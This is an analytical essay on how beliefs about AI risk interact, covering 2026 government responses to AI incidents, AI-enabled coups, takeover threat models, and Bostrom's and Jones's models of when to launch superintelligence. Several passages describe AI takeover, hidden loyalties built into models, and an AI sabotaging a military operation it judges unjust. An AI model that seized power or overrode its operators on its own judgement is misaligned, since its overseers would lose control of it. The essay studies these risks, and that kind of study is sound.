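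One difference is that anyone could tell whether a village still had smallpox cases. Perhaps, then, aligning something is hard mainly when you can't check what it is doing. This version is more plausible, and it does connect AI to its regulators. OpenAI found Astra harder to monitor than its predecessor. If developers can't tell what a model is doing, a regulator that relies on them can't either. According to Uuk, The Future Society and other groups complained in an open letter that the EU's most demanding obligations rest on companies' own declarations, and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify them.

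The resulting link is weak for most people. Suppose someone gives the principle a 50% chance of being true, and thinks that its truth would raise the chance that alignment is hard from 40% to 70% and the chance that governments fail from 40% to 60%. Their probability of government failure would then be only about six percentage points higher after learning that alignment is hard than after learning that it is easy. The principle also gives no reason to think that institutions are harder to align if AGI arrives in 2029 than if it arrives in 2059.

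In a discussion of how Yudkowsky and Christiano differ, one participant argued that people who think the world generally notices its problems and deals with them should worry less about alignment. Such people should defer more to mainstream machine-learning researchers, who worry less, and should expect those researchers to change course if they turn out to be wrong. A low opinion of institutions can therefore be a good reason for a higher p(doom), even though a short timeline is a poor reason for that opinion.

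### Stronger AI, stronger response

More capable AI may also frighten governments into doing more. One forum user, who put the chance of a singularity by 2030 at 50–55%, accepted only part of Kokotajlo's list. He agreed that takeoff would be faster but expected only somewhat less competence, because governments respond more strongly as a problem gets worse. His example was a "control system" that had worked for at least several months, apparently meaning that people became more careful during the pandemic as the danger rose. He expected the same once AI started to automate work.

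Another forum user pointed to cyber weapons. Around 2000, many people expected private companies to lead that field, but major states ended up directing the largest attacks, with private firms doing much of the work. He thought governments were very unlikely to ignore something as important as AGI.

A stronger government response to AI is not necessarily a better one. The governance writer answered that national governments can be ambitious on issues that get little public attention, but tend to do the smallest thing that will satisfy everyone on issues voters care about. He also feared that alarmed officials would conclude that China was building dangerous AGI and that their own country had to build safe AGI first.

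The argument for a stronger response also depends on people seeing what AI can do before it is too late. Governments would have plenty to react to if AGI arrived in 2030 after four years of lost jobs and rogue software, but nothing if it arrived that year without warning. So takeoff speed matters more here than the arrival date.

### What happened in 2026

The AI incidents of 2026 allow a rough check. The table separates the measures that new capabilities or incidents probably prompted from the one that was already scheduled.

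| Measure | Prompted by new capabilities or incidents? | Binding on companies? |
|---|---|---|
| US order on government checks before a model's release (June) | Apparently | No |
| EU powers to inspect models, restrict them and fine their makers (August) | No, the date was already in the AI Act | Yes |
| US–China dialogue and incident channel (September) | Probably | No |
| White House accord with six companies (September) | Yes | No |
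| EU questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents (November) | Yes | Partly, since inspections and fines could follow |

Governments reacted quickly to the incidents, but mostly with promises and talks. The only clearly binding measure in the table had been in development for years. This fits the predictions of both the forum user, who expected a response, and the governance writer, who expected a small one. We should expect the same from even a good legislature, because no government could have written and passed a major law between July and December.

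Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine a provider up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. Yet Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post. By late November the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since.

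Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) lists four layers of control in the one-page accord signed on 29 September: monitoring of models, an internal team to check the monitoring, an outside auditor, and a committee of independent directors. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, though Trump called it "morally binding". The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, has meanwhile opened an investigation that could compel executives to testify.

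In December, the companies that signed the accord agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

*Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, a commentary in the Slovenian newspaper Delo, points out that no federal law requires American companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government. Bills to change this have stalled in Congress. Some states have gone further. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The federal government's main centre for testing AI has a budget of $15 million a year, compared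 with almost $90 million for Britain's AI Security Institute, even though American developers released 59 notable models in 2025 and British developers released one.

A government can't pass on incidents it doesn't hear about, which limits the new channel between Washington and Beijing. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence" dialogue and the Chinese State Council an "AI" dialogue, but both promised talks on risks and a line for reporting incidents, according to statements quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said before the November summit in Shenzhen that the two sides would also compare how they test models before release, according to UA.News' *Bessent announces US-China dialogue on AI*. After the summit, he said that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's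 *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks mentions this.

China has fewer political obstacles to regulation and already has extensive rules. But according to Delo's commentary, several agencies share oversight, some lack technical skill, and many of the best experts work at institutes with no authority to demand access to companies' models. Officials have visited Chinese laboratories to discuss possible limits on releasing the most advanced models.

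### Slowness, unwillingness and incompetence

The best evidence about governments' competence comes from work they had agreed to do and had time to finish. EU member states were supposed to name a contact point for enforcing the AI Act by 2 August 2025. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), published by the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that only eight of the 27 had told the Commission of theirs by March 2026. The EU then postponed its rules for high-risk AI, partly because national authorities weren't ready and partly because the technical standards were late. These delays happened when no AI takeoff was under way, and governments had known the dates for years.

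But the EU could also act quickly. The law that postponed the high-risk rules entered into force on 27 July, and it also banned AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent. The ban began on 2 December, and the Commission sent questions about such apps to Google, Apple and Meta that day, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). The EU's record looks good on a narrow, visible harm but poor on building an administration across 27 countries, which seems closer to what preparing for AGI would involve.

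Much of the US government's record on AI reflects unwillingness to regulate. Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation" and calls AI "almost completely good", so the lack of binding federal rules is what his administration wants. Companies face competitive pressure. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new policy, it would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. A company can understand a danger and still decide that stopping alone would put it too far behind.

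Whether any of this looks incompetent also depends on how dangerous one thinks AI is. Someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 60% will see a voluntary one-page accord as negligent, while someone who has read the same news but puts the risk at 0.1% may think the accord is about right and the European rules are a blunder. A survey would therefore find that worried people rate governments' handling of AI lower, and this would not be irrational. But those ratings partly result from people's estimates of the risk, so a worried person can't use them as a separate reason to raise their estimate.

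The record of 2026 is still some evidence about whether governments will be ready for AGI. Suppose that record is twice as likely if they will be unready as if they will be ready. Someone who began the year thinking there was a 45% chance that governments would be ready should now put it at 29%, a bigger fall than Christiano's hypothetical change of dates would have produced. I would not push the ratio much higher, since no government in 2026 had to respond to an AI that had killed thousands of people, or to one that nobody could switch off. Governments responded to the pandemic in spring 2020 in ways that hardly anyone would have predicted from their behaviour in 2019.

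The accord's first deadlines are a better test, because optimists and pessimists expect different results. If all six companies have hired outside auditors by the end of December and the auditors find real faults, people who thought the accord was only for show should become a little more confident in voluntary rules. If the companies miss the deadlines and nobody objects, the accord's defenders should become less confident in voluntary rules.

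## Which AI risk beliefs should pull against each other?

A general sense of doom makes people more confident in every gloomy belief, but some gloomy beliefs are reasons to doubt others. For example, as noted earlier, if the difficulty of building AGI is held fixed, a slower takeoff means AGI arrives sooner. Someone who becomes more worried that AGI will come soon should therefore become less worried that takeoff will be fast.

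### Explaining away

Suppose AI escaping human control and an engineered pandemic each have a 30% chance of happening this century, independently of each other. Suppose also that either would be a catastrophe and that nothing else could cause one. The chance of a catastrophe this century is then 1 − 0.7 × 0.7 = 51%.

Learning that a catastrophe has happened should raise the probability of each cause from 30% to 59% (0.30 ÷ 0.51). Then learning that AI has escaped control should return the probability of a pandemic to 30%, because the escape already accounts for the catastrophe. The two causes are independent until the catastrophe is known, but after that, evidence for one lowers the probability of the other, an effect called explaining away.

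People sometimes treat their total AI risk as if it were known, although no forecaster has seen the catastrophe. Suppose someone takes a total of 51% from a forecaster they trust and attributes it to two independent causes, AI escape and a pandemic, at 30% each. If they raise AI escape to 45% and keep the total at 51%, they have to cut the pandemic to about 11%. But if they raised AI escape because of new evidence about AI, they should leave the pandemic at 30% and let the total rise to about 62%. Similarly, someone who started with a total of 51% and later accepted five independent routes to catastrophe at 30% each would have to raise the total to about 83%.

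A shared cause weakens the effect. If bad government makes both disasters more likely, the chance of a pandemic might be 50% where AI has escaped, though still 30% overall. After a catastrophe, the pandemic and the escape would each be 67% likely. Learning of the escape would then lower the chance of a pandemic to 50%, still above the original 30%.

Developers try to make an AI accept correction and to give it good values. In *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Davidson (2025) argues that an AI takeover would be strong evidence that they had failed to make it accept correction, but only moderate evidence that they had failed to give it good values, because an AI with fairly decent values might still seize power to act on them. A takeover therefore wouldn't prove that the AI had monstrous values, since the failure to make it accept correction could explain the takeover by itself.

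### Obedient AI and the people it obeys

In 1991 the leaders of a coup in Moscow ordered the Alpha Group, a special-forces unit, to storm the building where Boris Yeltsin and the democratic opposition were sheltering. The commanders refused, and the coup collapsed. An army of machines that reliably followed orders would have stormed the building. MacAskill and Davidson (2026), in *The importance of AI character*, give the commanders' refusal as an example of how much can depend on one decision to disobey.

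Forethought's 2025 report on the subject, which Davidson and colleagues summarise in *AI-enabled coups*, starts from the fact that even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom can refuse. AI that outdoes top human experts at designing weapons, planning and hacking could replace them. The report names three dangers:

- a leader could openly staff an army or a government with AI systems loyal only to that leader;
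- the head of an AI project could build in a hidden loyalty, which each generation of AI would pass on to the next;
- a few people could keep the strongest systems for themselves.

All three need an AI that does what somebody wants. So believing that developers will make AI obey its operators should lower a person's fear of AI takeover and raise their fear of a coup. In the invented figures below, AI can already seize a country.

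| | Chance of AI takeover | Chance that a small group seizes power |
|---|---|---|
| AI reliably obeys its operators | 2% | 20% |
| AI does not | 40% | 4% |

Someone who is 50% confident that AI will be obedient should put the risk of AI takeover at 21% and the risk of a coup at 12%. If they become 80% confident, the risk of takeover falls to about 10%, but the risk of a coup rises to 17%, so their total risk falls from 33% to 26%. A survey covering only AI takeover would miss the rise in coup risk and overstate the drop in total risk.

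The same survey might find that people who fear one danger also fear the other, because both require very capable AI. Forethought's paper describes the two threat models as similar. If one person gives 20% to AI becoming this capable and another gives 80%, and both give even odds that it will be obedient, the second person's estimates of both risks will be four times the first's. Disagreement about capability can therefore offset the negative correlation that disagreement about obedience produces.

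A successful coup would also be evidence that AI systems are obedient. In the comments on *AI-enabled coups*, one participant argued that it would be good news about alignment, since AI systems able to take over a country would have handed the power back to the person who asked for it. With the figures in the table, a successful coup should raise confidence in obedience from 50% to 83%. Another participant thought the evidence weaker, because a misaligned AI might keep a human leader as a front until it no longer needed one.

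Coups would succeed mostly where AI obeys, so they would mostly replace futures in which AI takeover was unlikely anyway. Another commenter missed this. They assumed that a human takeover would destroy a tenth of the future's value and an AI takeover all of it, and claimed that a coup that forestalls an AI takeover would therefore look like an improvement to anyone who puts the chance of AI takeover above 10%. On the figures above, that chance is 21% overall but only about 8% in the cases where a coup would succeed, so the coup would do slightly more harm than it prevented. The assumed tenth is also disputable. Davidson leans towards thinking that a human takeover would be worse than an AI one, partly because people who seize power are more likely to be vengeful or sadistic.

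Developers could aim for something other than obedience to operators. MacAskill and Davidson imagine a general who tells an AI to make a new regiment loyal to him alone. An AI that merely follows permitted instructions complies, while one trained to refuse such orders reports him. Expecting the second kind of alignment is a reason to worry less about both AI takeover and human takeover. However, an AI that acts on its own ethical judgement is harder to predict. In another of their scenarios, an AI sabotages a military operation that it reasonably considers unjust, and the government replaces it with a competitor's model that follows instructions. MacAskill and Davidson prefer clear rules, agreed across parties beforehand, about what an AI will refuse to do.

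Precautions can conflict in the same way. Keeping a dangerous model from the public makes it harder for criminals to misuse. But *The coup that arrived early*, a forum post, points out that one such scheme, Glasswing, leaves a small coalition of organisations in control of abilities that the Forethought report considers useful for a coup. Other measures help against more than one danger. Audits that look for hidden loyalties may also find misaligned goals, and good security stops insiders from tampering with an AI's training, whatever they want the AI to do.

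### If another disaster is likely anyway

In the first example, removing the danger of a pandemic would raise the chance of getting through the century from 49% to 70%. Removing a 30% risk gains only 21 points because in the other nine, AI would have caused a catastrophe anyway. If AI had a 90% chance of causing one, removing the pandemic risk would gain only three points. So the more certain a person is that AI will kill everyone, the less they should value protection against anything else. In the forum discussion *AI character is a big deal*, one participant suspected that another saw no point in any work except on misalignment because he thought AI takeover was so likely, and replied that alignment might well turn out not to be very difficult.

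Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, counts ignoring this background risk as one of the three mistakes. David Thorstad, a philosopher, had already made a more surprising version of the argument, about risks that come one century after another, in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022). Its simplest model, which he takes from Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski, gives every century that humanity survives the same value v and the same risk of extinction r. The expected value of the world is then:

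V = v(1 − r) ÷ r

At a risk of 20% per century, the world is worth four centuries of human life. At 0.1% it is worth 999.

If humanity survives this century, it gains v and begins the next one in the same position, so survival is worth v + V, which simplifies to v ÷ r. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f raises the chance of survival by f × r. Multiplying the two gives the value of the cut:

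(f × r) × (v ÷ r) = f × v

If the risk per century stays constant, halving it for this century is worth half a century of human life, whether the risk is 20% or 2%. Cutting it by one percentage point is worth less when the risk is higher. That cut is worth 0.05v at 20% and 0.5v at 2%, where v is the value of a century of human life. High risk alone therefore doesn't show that reducing risk now has enormous value, because if the risk stays high, humanity probably won't last long enough to enjoy the benefit.

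The usual reply is the "time of perils" hypothesis, which Thorstad traces to the astronomer Carl Sagan. It holds that risk is high now but will fall sharply if humanity gets through the next few centuries. Thorstad grants that this would restore the value of reducing risk, and his table shows by how much for an action that cuts this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%.

| Risk per century afterwards | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
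|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 2.8v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 26.9v | 0.1v |

If risk never falls, the same action is worth 0.1v. If the danger lasts two centuries and risk then falls to 0.1%, the action is worth 160 times as much. An increase this large requires the danger to be short and the risk afterwards to be very low.

Thorstad doubts that risk is high now and will later fall sharply. Pessimists think risk is high because technology has become so destructive, and future technology will be more powerful still, so they need a reason to expect that people will learn to manage it. One suggestion is that humanity will become wiser, but he finds it short on detail. He argues that even if a large country came to care about all of humanity and not only its own citizens, it would care at most twenty times as much about existential risk, while the predicted fall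 in risk would need a change orders of magnitude larger. Another suggestion is that richer societies will spend more on safety. He thinks this is the best of the arguments, but the economic model behind it treats consumption as the source of danger, whereas AI and engineered pathogens become dangerous through technical progress.

In the comments on a forum post also titled *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, one reader argued that a return to low risk after this century is not obviously stranger than a risk that rises and stays high. He reasoned that risk must have been low in the past because humanity has survived for so long, so high risk this century is already the surprising part. He compared this to people who catch a dangerous infection or get shot at, who usually either die or return to roughly their old risk of death. Hardly anyone faces a one-in-five chance of death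 in period after period. Another reader replied that technology need not behave like an illness. Risk might keep rising with technology or swing back and forth over long stretches, and several such patterns favour high risk in the centuries after this one. The first reader conceded that he had overlooked the swings, but still denied that such considerations could make a short period of danger astronomically unlikely.

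His argument doesn't need the hypothesis to be likely. Someone who gives 10% credence to its two-century version, with a later risk of 0.1%, and 90% to permanent danger should value the action at about 1.7v, which is 17 times its value under permanent danger alone. At 0.1% credence, the value is about 0.12v, and the hypothesis hardly matters. The disagreement is therefore about whether the right credence is closer to 10% or 0.1%.

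Thorstad sets aside, as too large for his paper, the argument that AI itself might end the dangerous period by putting civilisation under a single authority able to manage every other risk. This is often the main reason people worried about AI think the danger is temporary. It conflicts with the fear of coups, because an authority strong enough to keep humanity safe for thousands of centuries is the kind of power that *AI-enabled coups* warns a small group might seize. Someone who relies on such an authority to make the future valuable should think about who would control it.

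### Bad prospects and support for a fallback

Someone who expects severe damage and thinks current efforts to prevent it are weak has more reason to want a fallback. But in the survey that first made Heninger suspect a general factor of doom, people with these views were less supportive of geoengineering, which means deliberately intervening in the climate, for example by reflecting sunlight back into space. Astrid Dannenberg and Sonja Zitzelsberger surveyed 723 climate negotiators and scientists from 153 countries (Future Earth, *How do climate experts think about geoengineering?*, 2019).

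In Springer Nature Communities' *The future of geoengineering*, Dannenberg writes that she and Zitzelsberger had expected the experts most disillusioned with efforts to cut emissions, and most worried about damage, to be the most open to geoengineering. Those experts were less supportive. But experts who expected more damage in their own country were more open to it, as the researchers had predicted.

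Mood might explain the first result, but it doesn't fit the second well. If gloomy people simply disliked everything connected with the climate, those who were gloomy about their own countries should have been hostile too. The home-country result looks more like the usual reasoning about a fallback, where people with more to lose accept more risk. But it may partly reflect other differences between vulnerable and less vulnerable countries, so it doesn't rule out mood entirely.

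The first result can also be rational. *Determining our climate policy future*, a study of expert opinion, lists objections to geoengineering from the literature, and two of them are stronger for people who are more pessimistic. Geoengineering might give governments an excuse to cut emissions less, which should worry people most if they think governments are already looking for one. It might also replace one danger with another, and people who think the climate is easily destabilized have reason to fear both warming and attempts to counteract it.

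Distrust of governments can have the same effect. Suppose one expert thinks emissions cuts have a 40% chance of failing, and that governments would then have a 50% chance of running a geoengineering programme safely. The programme would be both needed and workable in 20% of cases. A more pessimistic expert might put those chances at 80% and 20%, which gives 16%. The second expert is more worried but has less reason to support the programme, because the government incompetence that makes emissions cuts likely to fail also makes the programme unlikely to work.

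If this explanation is right, experts should object more to fallbacks that need delicate long-term management than to simpler ones. In *Expert perceptions of the viability and importance of solar geoengineering*, a survey of climate experts in India and the United States, 3% supported deploying solar geoengineering and 35% opposed it, while 44% supported removing carbon dioxide from the air and 17% opposed it. A general dislike of technical fixes wouldn't produce that gap, though it would account for several of the other objections as well as this explanation does.

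People who think alignment research will fail should want fallbacks, such as closely monitoring untrusted systems or planning how to shut them down, unless they think these would fail for the same reasons or make companies more willing to take risks. A pessimist who opposes every fallback should be able to say which of these objections applies to each. Researchers at Forethought propose a political fallback: if evidence of misalignment is too weak to persuade the world to slow AI development, the danger of coups might.

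### Too weak to regulate, strong enough to ban?

Some pessimists believe that governments are too slow and weak to regulate AI, and also that a worldwide ban on advanced AI would hold. Each belief should lower their confidence in the other, because weak governments would have to enforce the ban. Suppose a ban would have a 60% chance of holding if governments were competent and a 10% chance if they were weak. Someone who is 90% sure that governments are weak should then give the ban a 15% chance of holding. To reach 80%, they would have to give weak governments at least a 78% chance of enforcing it, even if competent governments were certain to succeed.

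One way to reconcile the beliefs is to argue that a ban is easier to enforce than regulation. A regulator has to judge whether a particular model is safe, which even its developers may not know. An inspector enforcing a ban on large training runs has to find big data centres, which use a lot of electricity and depend on chips from a few suppliers. If that raised weak governments' chance of enforcing a ban from 10% to 40%, the overall chance would rise from 15% to 42%.

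Another is to notice the "if" in "a ban would hold if governments agreed to it". Governments that can negotiate a worldwide ban are less likely to be weak. Suppose competent governments would have a 50% chance of agreeing to one and weak governments 5%. Learning that governments had signed a ban should then lower the probability that they are weak from 90% to 47%, and raise the chance that the ban holds from 15% to about 36%, even if enforcement is no easier. But the chance that governments both sign a ban and keep it would still be only 3%. A person can consistently believe that a ban would have a fair chance once signed and that hoping for one is a poor plan. People often confuse these two beliefs when one side is discussing whether a ban would work and the other whether it will happen.

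The pessimist may also mean that governments are unwilling rather than incapable. A frightening accident could change their minds quickly without making their officials more skilled. That reconciles the beliefs only for people who expect such an accident before it is too late, so it doesn't work for someone who thinks that AGI will arrive without warning and that warning shots change nothing.

Someone who expects AGI to need little computing power has more reason to fear that it will come early, but less reason to trust a ban to prevent it. A ban on large training runs is easier to enforce while dangerous AI needs enormous data centres. Byrnes expects the AI he fears to need something like a single gaming graphics card, and inspectors can't find all of those. Even if he is wrong, better algorithms and cheaper chips would make a forbidden system easier to hide each year the ban lasted, as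 in Kokotajlo's scenario where North Korea builds AGI after a 15-year ban.

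## Which parts of an AI risk position are moral and not forecasts?

Two people can agree on when AGI will arrive, how fast takeoff will be and how likely AI is to kill everyone, and still disagree about whether anybody should build it. Their answers also depend on what they count as a loss, whose losses matter to them, how much they care about the distant future and how big a gamble they will accept. A p(doom) estimate can hide some of these moral judgements, because calling an outcome a "catastrophe" requires one.

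### What counts as a catastrophe?

People with opposite values could agree on whether an event met the Forecasting Research Institute's definition of a catastrophe, because the definition only counts deaths. Vaguer definitions leave more to judgement. Suppose someone gives AI a 30% chance of permanently taking control of the world, and thinks that if it does, it is equally likely to kill everyone, keep people alive but powerless, or govern so well that most people are glad. Their p(doom) is 10%, 20% or 30%, depending on which of these outcomes they call catastrophes, and they can't decide that from evidence about AI.

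Some people wouldn't consider even human extinction a loss. *Full speed ahead!* (Häggström, 2026) mentions "AI successionists", who favour AIs replacing the human race. A successionist could think replacement very likely and still answer "zero" to a survey question about the chance of catastrophe. That answer would look optimistic, although the successionist's forecast is the same as an alarmed person's.

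Support for AIs replacing humanity may rest partly on factual beliefs. Someone who welcomes replacement because they think AIs would have richer lives than ours should change their mind if they learn that AIs feel nothing. That discovery gives no reason to reconsider to someone who values intelligence whether or not anybody experiences anything, so their disagreement with people who would mourn humanity is purely moral.

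### Bostrom's argument for people alive today

A person-affecting view, as used here, counts only the interests of people who already exist. An impersonal view also counts people whose existence depends on our choices. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, works out what follows from the person-affecting view. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition, because about 170,000 people die every day and a well-aligned superintelligence might cure ageing.

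His simplest model offers a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, he assumes that everyone's yearly risk of death falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when:

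(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97%. The general version uses the yearly death rates before and after AGI, m₀ and m₁, and the quality of life before and after, q₀ and q₁:

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) ÷ (q₁ × m₀)

Life expectancy is one divided by the death rate, so m₀ is 1/40 and m₁ is 1/1,400. Bostrom also tries a case where superintelligence adds only 20 years, perhaps because it can't stop ageing. The table gives the highest acceptable risk in each case.

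| Quality of life after AGI | 1,400 years left | 60 years left |
|---|---|---|
| Same as now | 97.1% | 33.3% |
| Twice as good | 98.6% | 66.7% |
| Ten times as good | 99.7% | 93.3% |

The 97% figure therefore depends on a forecast about medicine as well as a moral view. A person who counts only existing people, but expects neither a cure for ageing nor a better quality of life, should refuse any risk above one in three.

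Discounting lowers the cutoff too. If each year of life counts 3% less than the one before, an expected 40 years is worth about 18 undiscounted years, and an expected 1,400 years only about 33. By Bostrom's formulas, the cutoff then falls from 97% to about 44%. It rises to about 72% if life after AGI is also twice as good. No forecast gives the right rate, because this discount covers only how much less a person cares about later years. Bostrom models the chance of dying separately.

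Attitudes to risk also matter. Bostrom notes that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubles their remaining life or kills them at once. Health economists have estimated that the value people place on a lifespan grows a little more slowly than its length, roughly as length to the power 0.74. Someone with those preferences would accept at most a 40% risk of death to double their life and a 93% risk to multiply it by 35. A person who cares only about their own lifespan would refuse a 10% risk of death for that 35-fold gain only if they valued 1,400 years at most 1.11 times as much as 40. Most people who find this gamble appalling probably care about something besides their own lifespan.

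### Why fast and slow safety progress both favour an early launch

In practice developers could also wait while safety research reduces the risk. Bostrom assumes that this research removes a fixed fraction of the remaining risk each year. Write r for the corresponding continuous rate, which is about 0.105 if the risk falls by 10% a year. Without discounting, life expectancy is highest if developers launch when the risk has fallen to:

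(m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r)

If the risk starts below this level, they should launch at once. With progress of 10% a year, the level is about 19%, so if the risk starts at 50%, they should wait 9.4 years.

Suppose safety research reduces the remaining risk from launching AI by only 1% a year. Waiting a year then cuts a 50% risk to 49.5%, which raises a person's chance of survival by half a percentage point. But one person in 40 dies of something else during that year, which lowers it by about 1.25 points, because half of those people would have died in the launch anyway. Waiting loses more than it gains, so the best time to launch is now. At 10% a year, the first year of waiting gains five points for the same loss. At 90% a year, the risk falls from 50% to 1% in 1.7 years, and waiting longer gains little. The longest waits therefore come at intermediate rates, when each year of research is worth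 waiting for but it takes many years to make the risk small.

The table shows the best delay for a starting risk of 50%.

| Yearly fall in the remaining risk | No discounting | 3% discount | 3% discount, life twice as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | None | Never launch | None |
| 0.1% | None | 142 years | None |
| 1% | None | 29 years | None |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.9 years | 3.2 years |
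| 90% | 1.7 years | 1.7 years | 1.5 years |
| 99% | 1 year | 1 year | 11 months |

In the middle column, slow progress produces the longest waits. The starting risk of 50% is above the 44% cutoff for a 3% discount, so launching isn't worth it until research has lowered the risk. A 142-year wait is close to "never", because about 97% of the people Bostrom is counting would have died by then. His result about slow progress therefore holds only when the starting risk is already below the cutoff for launching now to be better than never launching. Whether it is depends partly on how much someone discounts their own future.

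Even if only people alive today count, their interests conflict. With safety progress of 10% a year, a starting risk of 50% and no discounting, someone with eight years left to live should want an immediate launch, while someone with 60 years left should want to wait almost 13 years. Bostrom points out that giving extra weight to the worst off, as many theories of justice do, usually favours an earlier launch, because the old, sick and poor have less to lose and less time to wait. But someone who thinks life beyond about 70 adds little should favour a later launch, because on that view the young have the most to lose and there is less to gain from superintelligence.

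### If future people count too

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom took the impersonal view and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. He now sums up that paper as showing that even very long delays in technology can be worth it if they lower existential risk. Suppose humanity could flourish for a billion years. A one-percentage-point cut in the risk of extinction would then be worth ten million years of flourishing, which would justify a delay of almost that length. Thorstad argued that such calculations assume other dangers will become small enough for humanity to last that long. Häggström recalls that in 2013 Bostrom valued cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point at least a hundred times as highly as a million lives.

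In the timing model, the same forecasts give different best waits depending on this moral choice. On the person-affecting view, each year of delay means that 2.5% of the people who might have benefited no longer can. On the impersonal view, the main harm of delay is the chance that something other than AI destroys humanity in that year. If that chance is 0.1%, and a successful launch would remove it, the best wait is about 38 years on the impersonal view and nine on the person-affecting view, for a starting risk of 50% and progress of 10% a year.

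Philosophers haven't settled which view is right. Elliott Thornley's *A Non-Identity Dilemma for Person-Affecting Views* (2024) argues against every version of the idea that, other things equal, we are allowed but not required to create people with good lives. That idea is weaker than Bostrom's starting point. Someone could hold it and still think extinction would be terrible because living people want humanity to continue.

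### Jones on what extra wealth is worth

Bostrom's results come mostly from longer lives. *The A.I. Dilemma*, by the economist Charles Jones (working paper 2023, journal version 2024), starts with higher consumption. In its first model, AI makes consumption per person grow by 10% a year, but each year of using it carries a 1% chance of extinction. A year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000, roughly six times a person's yearly consumption. As people get richer, staying alive becomes more valuable compared with buying more things. Jones shows that they should stop using the AI when a year of life is worth ten times yearly consumption (the 10% growth rate divided by the 1% risk).

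How long people should use the AI depends on how fast the value of extra consumption falls, which economists measure with a number called γ (gamma). If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. With a yearly extinction risk of 1%, people should then use the AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, they should stop after 4.5 years, with 57% more consumption and a total risk of 4%. If γ is 3, they should accept a total risk of 2%. If the yearly risk is 2%, they shouldn't use the AI at all, even if γ is 1, because a year of life is worth more than five times a year's consumption.

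Jones's second model has a single risk that people either take or refuse. This table gives the highest risk worth taking.

| γ | Consumption grows 10% a year | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When γ is above 1, wellbeing has an upper limit, so even infinite wealth isn't worth much more than rapid growth. Extra years of life don't lose value in the same way. In the last column, AI cuts the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which doubles life expectancy to 200 years. With Jones's 1% discount rate, Bostrom's method gives a cutoff of 25% for that gain in lifespan alone. Nearly all the tolerance for risk in the bottom two rows therefore comes from longer life. Bostrom and Jones disagree mainly about how much longer people would live and how much to discount the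 extra years, and only the discounting is a question of values.

Jones also found that caring more about the future can raise or lower the acceptable risk. With γ at 2 and infinite consumption, lowering the discount rate cuts the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI doesn't extend life. If AI halves the death rate, the same change raises it from 30% to 91%, because a great many future people would also live longer. The second result doesn't directly conflict with *Astronomical Waste*, because people in Jones's model must use the AI now or never. If they could wait for a safer version, future generations could have the longer lives without taking that risk. Jones says it may be best to delay while the risk can still fall. Houlden (2024) extended *The AI Dilemma* by adding safety progress to the model. After he corrected a coding error in 2025, some pause was best in certain cases.

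### Replies to Bostrom

Many objections to Bostrom concern what he leaves out. Commenting on the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the alignment researcher Jan Kulveit wrote that ordinary people have values that life-years don't capture. They want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and they may want to live in a world they understand. Bostrom replied that he wouldn't argue the person-affecting stance is correct. He thinks it may be part of a better, more complicated view, and that it helps to study the parts one at a time. He also argued that concern for family roughly cancels out, because grandparents want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake and grandchildren want an earlier one for their grandparents'.

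Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, objected that the moral assumption settles the answer before any modelling starts. He wrote that any earlier generation that reasoned this way would have gambled everything on a tiny chance of immortality. He pointed to climate policy and nuclear waste as evidence that governments care about people not yet born. Bostrom replied that governments come closer to serving living citizens than to weighing all possible future people equally, and that they leave later generations in debt. Another commenter cited a survey in which people who were asked directly did not find human extinction uniquely bad.

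This evidence suggests that people care less about future generations than about themselves, but Bostrom's formula assumes that they don't care about them at all. If someone thinks humanity would survive without superintelligence, and values that survival as much as an extra 100 years of their own life, the highest risk they would accept falls from 97% to 91%. If they value it as much as 1,400 extra years, the limit is 49%, and to refuse every risk above 10% they would have to value it as much as about 12,200 extra years. Habryka is right that the assumption matters, but a mild concern for the future isn't enough to overturn the result.

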